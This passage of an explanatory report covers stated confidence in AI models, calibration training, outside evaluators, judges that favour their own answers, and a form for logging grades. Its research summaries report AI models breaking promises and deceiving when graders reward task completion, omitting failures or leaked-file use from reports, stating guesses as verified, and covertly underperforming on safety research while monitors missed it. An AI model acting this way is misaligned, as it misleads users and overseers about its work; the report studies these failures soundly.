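This reward is closely related to the abstention penalty. Multiplying the scores of Kalai and colleagues by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. If a model answers whenever the threshold $t$ is below its confidence $q$, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $q - q^2/2$ when it is right and $-q^2/2$ when it is wrong. This is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so scoring a stated confidence with their reward is like giving the exam at every threshold and averaging the results.

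The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often lacked the information to answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards based only on whether its answers were right, and asked for its confidence only afterward. They also trained a separate model to rate that copy's answers.

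| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: AUROC | Other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate model rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

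The "other tests" are six sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, which the models had not trained on.

After right-or-wrong training, the model's ECE equaled its error rate on HotpotQA and on the other tests, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always states 100% confidence gets the same figures, so this one must have come very close to doing that. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's only because it got more answers right.

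This looks like an uncorrected error. The copy never stated a confidence during training, so no reward could have directly taught it to state a high one. Its token probabilities ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.72, but its stated confidence did not rank them at all, so its reports left out useful information that those probabilities contained.

The calibration reward corrected much of the miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But on HotpotQA, a large part of the improvement came from lowering the model's average stated confidence. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with the trained model's Brier score of 0.21. On the other tests, the trained model's ECE of 0.21 was half the base model's, but still too high to treat its stated confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

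The separate rater did nearly as well as the self-reporting model on HotpotQA and clearly worse elsewhere, so a trained self-report can sometimes beat a trained outside rater. This doesn't show that the self-reporting model had privileged knowledge, because the two were different models with different training, and anyone can see from the text that a needed paragraph is missing.

In mathematics, training on 15,000 problems gave an expected calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 after training that graded answers only as right or wrong. Showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training gave the best calibration of all, but considerably reduced accuracy on other subjects.

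#### A failed attempt and its repair

Cacioli (2026) found in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that small choices in the training data can ruin this kind of training. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then trained on examples of an answer with its target confidence.

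Cacioli preregistered a plan to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods. After this training, AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then trained again on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A copy trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not just from practice with the format. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so its stated confidence was decent for sorting answers but a bad estimate of the probability that an answer was right. Accuracy stayed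 low, at 49.7%.

The second result is exploratory because Cacioli changed the method after the first attempt failed, and it comes from one small model. Still, the failure is a useful warning to developers that a model trained only on good answers with high confidence attached may never learn when to state lower confidence.

### Learning what the grader wants

A calibration reward gives honest reports the highest score. But if a model has learned to track its grader, it may be honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to track their graders.

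The researchers used *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of training, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version's documents reversed these roles.

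The documents had to describe the two parties as wanting conflicting things. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Next, each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It then had to do a programming task that required the tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

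| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it had learned about its grader. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled in its reasoning that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, planned to make the promise and break it, and called this deception. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, what it had learned about its grader also made a small difference early in training and a large one late.

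Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. The increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints were not simply better at absorbing documents about authorities.

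The experiment is strong evidence that what a model has learned about its grader can make it dishonest. It's weaker evidence about the models people use, because these checkpoints had no safety training and came from a single run. It also didn't measure stated confidence. If the finding carries over to stated confidence, a model might state well-calibrated numbers on tests that appear to score calibration and inflated ones elsewhere. That would be a reason to keep assigned grades out of its reward. The tests of the calibration reward can't rule out this behavior, because they all asked for confidence in much the same way as the training did.

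A model can also express doubt because graders reward it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes weakening an internal signal associated with being graded while the model did programming tasks from its training. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as "judgment calls", remarked less on its own good conduct, and declared less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, so some of its hedging was apparently there because graders liked it. A model that admits doubts may therefore not be reporting them accurately. Anthropic found that the signal was weaker in real programming sessions than in training, but other features of the training tasks also affected these habits.

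### Reports on finished work

Models increasingly do long tasks and then report on what they did. "All tests pass" is a self-report much like "95% sure", and a busy user may not check either one.

For the same system card, Anthropic gave models records of programming sessions that had gone wrong, for example because tests had failed or a requested feature was missing. It asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looked great, and counted the summary as dishonest if it left out the failure. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5, and so Fable 5, did slightly worse than Opus 4.8, but all three were far more honest than the older models.

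Anthropic deliberately chose sessions in which the model that did the work went on to mislead the user. These records were unusually likely to prompt misleading summaries, so the figure of over half is not a rate for everyday work. The model under test was also summarizing work it hadn't done, and may have overlooked some failures. Anthropic says there is no clear line between ignoring a mistake and missing it. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, since all the models were given the same kind of record.

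Models disclose more when asked directly than when left to volunteer information. In another test, Claude models worked on problems whose answers were easy to find in files they weren't supposed to use. When a follow-up message asked whether they had seen leaked information, those that had seen it admitted it in the vast majority of cases. They were less forthcoming without a follow-up. Even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it had found some.

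Calling the use of leaked information "cheating" made every Claude model less likely to mention that use in its final explanation. This is better evidence of misstatement than the summaries, because the label changed what the models reported about facts they had already seen.

Anthropic found more direct evidence when it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5. In a "surprising number of cases", the model confidently stated an answer that it had privately treated as a guess. Given a puzzle about folding a paper cube, for example, it wrote privately that the typical answer was B and that it would go with that. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had checked. The private reasoning shows that the model left out its grounds for doubt, which a calibration test would not show because it records only the stated confidence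 and whether the answer was right.

A mismatch between reasoning and answer does not always have such a plausible purpose. In another episode, Opus 5 had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82. The change had no obvious benefit and may simply have been a slip. Still, it shows that the confidence a user sees and relies on can differ from the one the model reached in its reasoning.

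Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. When an early version of Opus 5 invented facts, the descriptions sometimes labeled the content as fabricated. This would suggest misstatement, but the tool's descriptions can themselves be false, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as a reliable reading of the model's thoughts. Honesty in one kind of report didn't guarantee honesty in another. Opus 5 was much better than recent models at disclosing bad or lazy work in simulated conversations, but people who tried it before release complained of overconfident claims followed by theatrical retractions.

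A model may also do worse work than it could and not report it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in programming tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose the difference. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which is hard to explain as an uncorrected error. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and a user who saw only one version of the task and the model's account of it would have had little chance of noticing.

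## Choosing an outside evaluator and testing its independence

A user who does not want to rely on a model's account of its own work needs someone or something else to grade that work. For the answer "Geoffrey Hinton", the options range from asking the same model again to checking the official list of winners. They differ in what information they add and in how likely they are to repeat any mistake the model made.

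| Evaluator | Information it can use | What it shares with the source |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a second pass | The question and the finished answer | All of its training, including any false belief behind the answer |
| Another model as judge | The question, the answer and its own training | Much of the same public text, and often the same mistakes |
| A calibrator, meaning a model trained on marked answers | The question, the answer and a record of which past answers were right | Whatever its underlying model has in common with the source |
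| A probe on hidden states | The source's internal numbers and a record of marked answers | Nearly everything, since its only view of the question is the source's own processing |
| A human expert | The question, the answer, personal knowledge and other documents | Popular misconceptions, but probably little else |
| A direct check by tool or document | A test result, a calculation or a written record | Nothing, unless the source wrote the test or the document |

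A second pass by the same model is cheap and needs no second supplier, but it is not really an outside evaluation. Most users of commercial models cannot use probes.

### Pinocchio, a grader trained on past answers

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, compared several of these options on the same answers. Pinocchio is a calibrator that reads a question and a model's answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The researchers built it in three steps:

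1. They collected answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 tests. They preferred tests on which strong models get between 20% and 80% right, because a grader can't learn what errors look like from a set with hardly any errors.
2. They marked the answers. A program compared them with the answer key on 15 of the tests, and GPT-5-mini marked the other five against a rubric.
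3. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 32,419 marked answers. It had to reply either "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability it gave to "correct" became the grade.

They then tested Pinocchio on 1,953 answers to questions that were not in the training set.

| Grader | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
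| Stated confidence after isotonic recalibration | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Untrained model judge (GPT-5-mini) | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

The untrained judge was an outsider for most of these answers, but it ranked them worse than the sources' own stated confidence did. It had no answer key or record of past errors, and many of the questions were probably too hard for it. Being an outsider is therefore not enough to make a judge a good grader. A stronger judge might have done much better, but Pinocchio's advantage seems to come mainly from its record of marked answers, since a version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the full one.

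The gap between Pinocchio and stated confidence may be smaller for the newest models, whose stated confidence ranked answers much better in the satellite-image test. The model-by-model comparison of Pinocchio and stated confidence covers only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.862 on the four stronger models, but the researchers give no stated-confidence figures for them.

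Pinocchio looks worse on ECE than recalibrated stated confidence. *Isotonic recalibration* replaces each stated number with the accuracy observed around that number in a set of marked answers, and never maps a higher stated number to a lower accuracy. It cut the ECE to 0.009, against 0.107 for Pinocchio, which had no such correction. But about 53% of the answers were right, so a grader that gave every answer 0.53 would have had a Brier score of about 0.249. Recalibrated stated confidence did only slightly better, at 0.231. The corrected numbers were right on average but gave little help in choosing which answers to check.

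#### Reading the answer or only the question

A grader can get a high AUROC without reading the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows this with a simulation in which each of 100,000 questions has a random difficulty, and each answer's chance of being right depends only on that difficulty. A scorer that uses only the difficulty gets an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Pinocchio's AUROC of 0.863 could therefore come almost entirely from recognizing hard questions.

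Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pinocchio's scores depend on the answers, and not only on the questions, using 397 questions that some of the source models got right and others got wrong. A scorer that ignored the answers would give every answer to the same question the same score, so its AUROC within each question would be 0.5. Pinocchio's was 0.726, so it does use the answers. It doesn't depend much on expressions of doubt, since adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed its overall AUROC by less than 0.02.

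Pinocchio's input included the names of the test and the source model. Without them, its AUROC fell to 0.813, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use, where questions aren't labeled with a test name. Results also varied by subject. AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed set of mathematics, coding and reasoning, 0.773 on SimpleQA, the source of the Rosenblatt question, and 0.653 on the graduate-level science test GPQA. Pinocchio gave 48 wrong answers a grade above 0.9, often because a plausible description did not match the picture in the question.

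#### New models, new subjects and 100 marked answers

Pinocchio also worked on 13 models whose answers it had never seen, averaging an AUROC of 0.814. On GPT-6 Astra, which was released after Pinocchio was trained, it scored 0.804. An earlier version trained on only the four strongest models did much worse, averaging 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding answers from the three weaker models raised the average to 0.814, but it also added almost 13,000 training examples, so the variety of errors may not fully explain the improvement.

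The grades transferred less well than the ranking. On four unseen open models, the combined ECE was 0.259. Hayes and colleagues reduced it to 0.058 by isotonic recalibration on 100 marked answers from each model. When they left a subject area out of the training, the ECE on that area was 0.271, and recalibrating on about 100 marked answers from it reduced the ECE to 0.050.

However, ranking was worse on subjects left out of the training, and recalibrating on the 100 answers did not fix this. Recalibration changes the number attached to a score but leaves the order of the answers essentially unchanged. An office that starts using a model on contract law can correct an inflated scale by marking about 100 answers, but if the grader can't tell good contract-law answers from bad ones, it needs more training.

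### When a second pass by the same model helps

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small open models check their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model first chose the option whose words had the highest geometric mean probability, then judged that choice in a second pass, with P(True) as the score. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models. The last column uses the product of the word probabilities, which needs no second pass but sometimes selects a different answer.

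| Model and test | Geometric mean | Second pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

A second pass by Qwen 7B was very useful on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. A user who accepted a 10% error rate could have kept 46% of the answers using the second pass, compared with 33% using the product and less than 1% using the geometric mean. The rise from 0.555 to 0.886 overstates the benefit of the second pass because the geometric mean was a weak baseline.

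The questions in TruthfulQA invite popular myths and other common misconceptions as answers. On these questions, a second pass helped Qwen 7B only a little and made TinyLlama much worse, so that it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. This is possibly because a model can catch a slip in its reasoning by going over it again, but will probably approve a myth both times if it has learned the myth as fact. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but warns that the two tests differ in several ways.

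The models also needed some ability in the subject to benefit from checking. On ARC-Challenge, the three that got between 49% and 60% right all gained a lot. The other two got about 28% right, close to guessing, and gained little or nothing. A second pass is therefore most promising for reasoning problems that a model can often solve. Where token probabilities are available, a user should test the second pass against them before paying for it.

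### Judges that favor their own answers

Many researchers use one model to judge answers from several models, often including its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight showed this bias.

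Every judge ranked the same text, so the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate the bias. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so the name itself is an unlikely cause. More likely, a model writes the kind of answer it rates highly. The study compares each judge only with other models, so it does not show whether the favored answers were medically worse.

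Some AI judges favor their own work much more than others do. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientific requests, measured this after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's work. GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard, while Grok 4.5 favored its own by only 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest judge overall, so a strict judge can still favor its own work. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges favoring models from their own family.

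Greater ability doesn't remove the problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), for example, DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge overall than Llama 4 Scout but a less accurate one when its own answer was wrong, which is when a user most needs the evaluator to disagree.

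### Errors that different models share

Choosing a judge that did not write the answer avoids direct self-preference, but the judge may still make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

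Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. The source gets 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and the judge gets 20 of those 30 wrong too. If both chose their wrong answers at random, the judge would pass about 7 of the source's errors. If they chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20 questions, it would pass 12.

Part of the agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would lead people to agree more than a third of the time too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, estimated from how often other models choose the same wrong answer. With a similar correction, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors on GPQA, but there were only 12 shared errors and the result was not statistically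 significant. A better baseline helps explain why models agree, but a user relying on the judge gets the same false approval whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues found that two models share more errors when they come from the same company, and also when both are accurate, even if they come from different companies. A user who picks two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore get less independence than they expect.

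Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often chose a different one.

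A judge from a different model family is still usually the better choice. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of approved answers that are right minus the source's overall accuracy. If 70% of a source's answers are right, and 80% of the ones a judge approves are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and tended to be largest when the judge came from another family. Verification helped most with mathematical and logical problems.

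Strong models gained little from checking their own work, possibly because they had already checked it while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### A test of independence

A user can't read an evaluator's independence off the maker's name, but can measure it on questions with known answers:

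1. Find questions that both the source and a comparison model got wrong.
2. Show the evaluator each wrong answer in a fresh conversation, without naming the author, and ask whether the answer is right.
3. Compare how often it approves the source's wrong answers with how often it approves the comparison model's.
4. Repeat this with right answers, because an evaluator that rejects everything would show no gap in step 3.

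Suppose there are 200 such questions, and the evaluator approves 130 of the source's wrong answers (65%) and 100 of the comparison model's (50%). With samples this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 10 points, so the 15-point gap suggests that the evaluator shares some of the source's blind spots.

This affects how strongly the evaluator's approval indicates that an answer is right. For example, if the source gives 1,000 answers, 700 right and 300 wrong, and the evaluator approves 90% of the right ones, it approves 630 right answers. Someone who had tested it only on the comparison model's errors would expect it to approve 50% of the wrong answers, or 150, so that 630 of 780 approved answers (81%) would be right. It actually approves 65% of the source's wrong answers, or 195, so only 630 of 825 (76%) are right. The verifier gain is 6 points instead of the expected 11.

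A test of self-preference must use the same questions for the judge and the other model, because a judge is likely to misjudge anyone's answer to a question it can't answer itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with this control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They compared how strongly a judge supported its own wrong answer with how strongly it supported another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods.

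The remainder was substantial for some larger models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B still gave its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more support than other models' wrong answers, while the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was under 1 point. Without the control, a user might have rejected the wrong model as a judge.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on questions about medical images. Six small open models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each answer. All six approved their own errors more readily, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The adjusted odds of approval were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a judge that approves 60% of other models' errors would approve about 78% to 93% of its own. Part of this effect may come from questions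 that the judge itself could not answer, the problem that Roytburg and colleagues controlled for.

An evaluator with a small gap must also catch errors to be useful. When the models in this study checked their own work, they approved 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. An evaluator that approved 71% of everyone's wrong answers would pass the independence test but miss most errors.

The choice of comparison model can also hide an evaluator's lack of independence. If the comparison model gave the same wrong answer as the source on 120 of the 200 questions, the evaluator could hardly treat those answers differently, so the whole gap of 30 approvals comes from the other 80 questions, where it amounts to 38 percentage points. A user should therefore choose a comparison model that differs from the source as much as possible, and look separately at the questions on which the two models' wrong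 answers differ.

#### A narrower question

Jin and colleagues also tried to make a model a better judge of its own answers. They hid the first answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, but this did not help much, because in 79.0% of cases the model repeated the original error or gave a compatible one.

Asking a narrower question worked better. Suppose a model diagnoses fluid in the left lung from an X-ray, and a fresh attempt places it in the right lung. The method turns this disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side of the image has the cloudy area. The model answers without seeing either diagnosis, and a further step matches its answer to one of the two. The rate of approving wrong answers was 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method.

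The improved judge was still poor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The narrow question helps because the model has to report something in the image that could prove the answer wrong, but that observation still comes from the model that made the original mistake.

### Human experts and direct checks

A human expert's mistakes are less likely to match the source's, but expert time is expensive. Ansari and colleagues consider it untenable for people to review thousands of medical cases for several models. Experts can also know less than the source. Hayes and colleagues put expert accuracy on GPQA at about 65%, while the models in their test got 71% right. An expert grading from memory would sometimes reject correct answers to such questions, so it's better to give experts time and access to the literature.

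A calibrator's grades can be used to choose which answers an expert reads first. In the Pinocchio test, reviewers starting with the lowest grades would have had to read 79% of the answers to raise overall accuracy to 95%. In random order, they would have had to read about 89%, since about 47% of the answers were wrong and correcting the errors in a random 89% would leave about 5% wrong. The grades therefore save about 10 percentage points of reading. The paper puts the random-order figure at 100%, which would make the saving 21 points.

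For many questions, a direct check is better than any opinion, because its result does not depend on how convincing the answer sounds or on what the evaluator learned in training. A user can run the code, redo the calculation or open the official list of winners.

But direct checks can also be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examined programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. In one category, one program rejected 50.0% of the answers that were correct but written differently from the key. The programs also accepted 16.0% of the tested answers that were off by one. Code can pass every test and still lack a feature that nobody tested, and if the model wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

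### When nobody can check the answer

Suppose a company asks a model whether a planned factory will still be profitable in 2040, and the model's answer is yes, with 80% confidence. No list or calculation can show today whether that answer is correct. *Read Your Own Mind* raises the objection that, without an external verifier, a model's own confidence is the only available indication that it is right.

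This objection also undermines the self-report. If nobody can check answers of this kind, nobody knows how often they are correct when the model's stated confidence is 80%. Any reason to trust that number must come from other questions, whose answers someone could check. A calibrator's grade rests on the same kind of evidence, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the self-report.

An evaluator can sometimes use a model's reasoning as well as its self-report. The same study found that DeepSeek R1's stated confidence was almost useless without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.56, but the AUROC rose to 0.80 when the model first reasoned for a few hundred words. A separate model that read only this reasoning could produce very similar confidence ratings. This method works only if the user can see the reasoning, and it estimates the first model's confidence, not whether its answer is correct.

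A user can also check parts of the answer today. The factory forecast may rely on current steel prices, a cited market report and some arithmetic. A serious error in any of these is good evidence against the forecast. Even if all three are correct, the forecast may still be wrong, because its main assumption about demand in 2040 remains untested.

Another substitute is a record on similar questions that have since been settled, such as forecasts about older factories made only from information available at the time. A good record on those questions may not carry over to the new one. Pinocchio ranked answers less well in subjects missing from its training, and correcting its scale took about 100 marked answers from the new subject, which the company lacks. The model may also have learned how the older factories fared, which would inflate its record.

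Finally, *Calibration Is Not Enough* proposes three tests of a confidence score that don't require knowing the right answers. The score should stay about the same when the user rewords the prompt, stay the same when the answer is worded differently, and change when the answer's meaning changes. If the model gives 80% to both "yes, it will be profitable" and "no, it won't", the number is worthless to the company. But a model that is consistently and confidently wrong can pass all three tests, so they can reveal a bad confidence score but can't show that a score is accurate.

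If these substitutes give no basis for a grade, the company can record the forecast as F6, as an Army officer would, and treat the 80% as only the model's estimate.

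## Keeping stated confidence and assigned grade separate in practice

An office that records both a model's stated confidence, such as "80%", and an assigned grade, such as F6, needs a form with a field for each. The proposed form below copies the separate fields of police and military reports and adds details that the experiments on language models suggest an office will need later. The last column shows the form filled in for the answer about the Rosenblatt award, with an invented record and evaluator.

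| Field | What the office writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that someone could check | Geoffrey Hinton received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award |
| Basis offered | The model's account of where the answer came from, if it gave one | None |
| Stated confidence | The number, the exact prompt that asked for it, the model version and the date | 0.95, from a separate request on a scale from 0 to 100 |
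| Record | How often this version was right on this kind of question when it gave a similar number | 432 of 600 right at 0.9 or above |
| Assigned grade | The evaluator's verdict | Fail |
| Evaluator | Who or what graded the answer, and what they could see | A second model from another company, which saw the question and answer but could not search the web |

The record corresponds to the Army's letter, since both depend on past reporting, and the assigned grade corresponds to the Army's number. The office adds the outcome when someone learns whether the claim was true.

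Each entry should contain only one claim. The College of Policing asks officers to put unrelated items from the same source on separate reports, and there is even more reason to separate an AI system's claims. If an answer gives one confidence number for five claims and four turn out to be right, nobody can tell whether the number was too high.

When a model states no confidence, the field for it should stay empty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a program that does this when it splits a model's reply into a final answer, a confidence and a copy of its reasoning. An office that entered 0.5 instead would later be scoring its own guess as if it were the model's.

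The basis has its own field because the office can check it, as it can check an informant's account of access. The last field matters because a "pass" from someone who opened the list of winners means much more than one from a model working from memory. Police officers who research a report before submitting it have to name the databases they searched, and the College warns them that corroboration must not come from the same original source. If the evaluator only found the web page that the model had read, a reader could see that by comparing the two fields.

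### The order of work and its costs

The office first saves the answer, then asks for the confidence in a new request that contains the question and the saved answer. Kumaran used a prompt of this kind, which asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean, and forbids any other output. Because the answer is already saved, staff can repeat or reword the confidence request without changing the answer.

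Once the office has chosen a wording, it should keep it, since equivalent prompts produced different numbers in the trivia test. The prompt also shouldn't mention what the office will do with the number. Asking for the confidence separately takes one short extra request per answer. If that is too much, the office could ask for the answer and the confidence together, which worked about as well on trivia, but then it should always ask that way.

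The evaluator then grades a copy of the entry that omits the stated confidence and the record. Police intelligence units similarly protect sources by removing their details from a report, giving the new version its own reference number, linking it to the original and storing the original securely. Hiding the stated confidence takes almost no effort, but the grading may range from a small-model run costing a fraction of a cent to an hour of an expert's work.

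Using a cheap evaluator to choose which answers a person reviews can save money. Hayes and colleagues estimate the saving for 1,006 answers to scientific and medical questions, assuming that a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automated reply $0.50. Sending every answer to a physician would cost $25,150. Using Pinocchio to sort them would cost $11,654, but 26 wrong answers would get through without review. The estimated saving is probably too high, because the held-out test contained only about 500 answers from these question sets, so Pinocchio may have been trained on some of the 1,006.

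Once the grade is assigned, someone compares it with the stated confidence and logs any disagreement. This takes seconds, though resolving a disagreement can take much longer.

Scoring outcomes usually takes more time than any other step. At five minutes each, 1,000 answers take about 83 hours. The scoring also has to be accurate, because right answers marked wrong would distort the record, as they did at first in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues.

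The office should also keep its grades out of the model's reward where it can, because a model rewarded for accepted answers can gain by overstating its confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the model that answers never sees the judge's verdicts. Keeping the grades separate removes a source of training data, but a developer can still reward calibrated confidence using other questions with known answers, so that the office's record remains a fair test. Users of commercial models have less control over this, since they may not know what the developer trains on.

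### Why the evaluator should not see the number

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to shift their estimate toward it, even when the number is random. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight AI judges, which graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4.

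Seven of the eight judges then gave lower grades on average. The average grade from GPT-4.1 fell by 0.41 points, and its share of grades at or above the pass mark fell by 14 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points.

The same researchers also used real messages from a company's compliance system, which people had classified as compliant, drifting or prohibited. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older program had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see that program's label and only 11.3% when it did. On another 219 messages that the older program had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

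A warning to ignore the earlier verdict did not work reliably. It removed the estimated loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but when GPT-4.1 graded a text from 0 to 5, the grade dropped about as much as it did without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger.

The grading test used only low prior scores, so it doesn't show that a high number such as 95% would raise a grade. The prompt with the score also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, which may have caused part of the effect.

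An evaluator can sometimes work without even seeing the answer. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) tried this on texts that might favor, oppose or take no position on a subject such as face masks. A verifier, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the evidence for each possible position from 0 to 3 without knowing which one the source model had chosen. The risk of error was the highest rating for any other position minus the rating for the chosen one. If the verifier rates the evidence 3 for "against" and 1 for "favor", and the source model chose "favor", the risk is 3 − 1 = 2, and a person should check that answer early.

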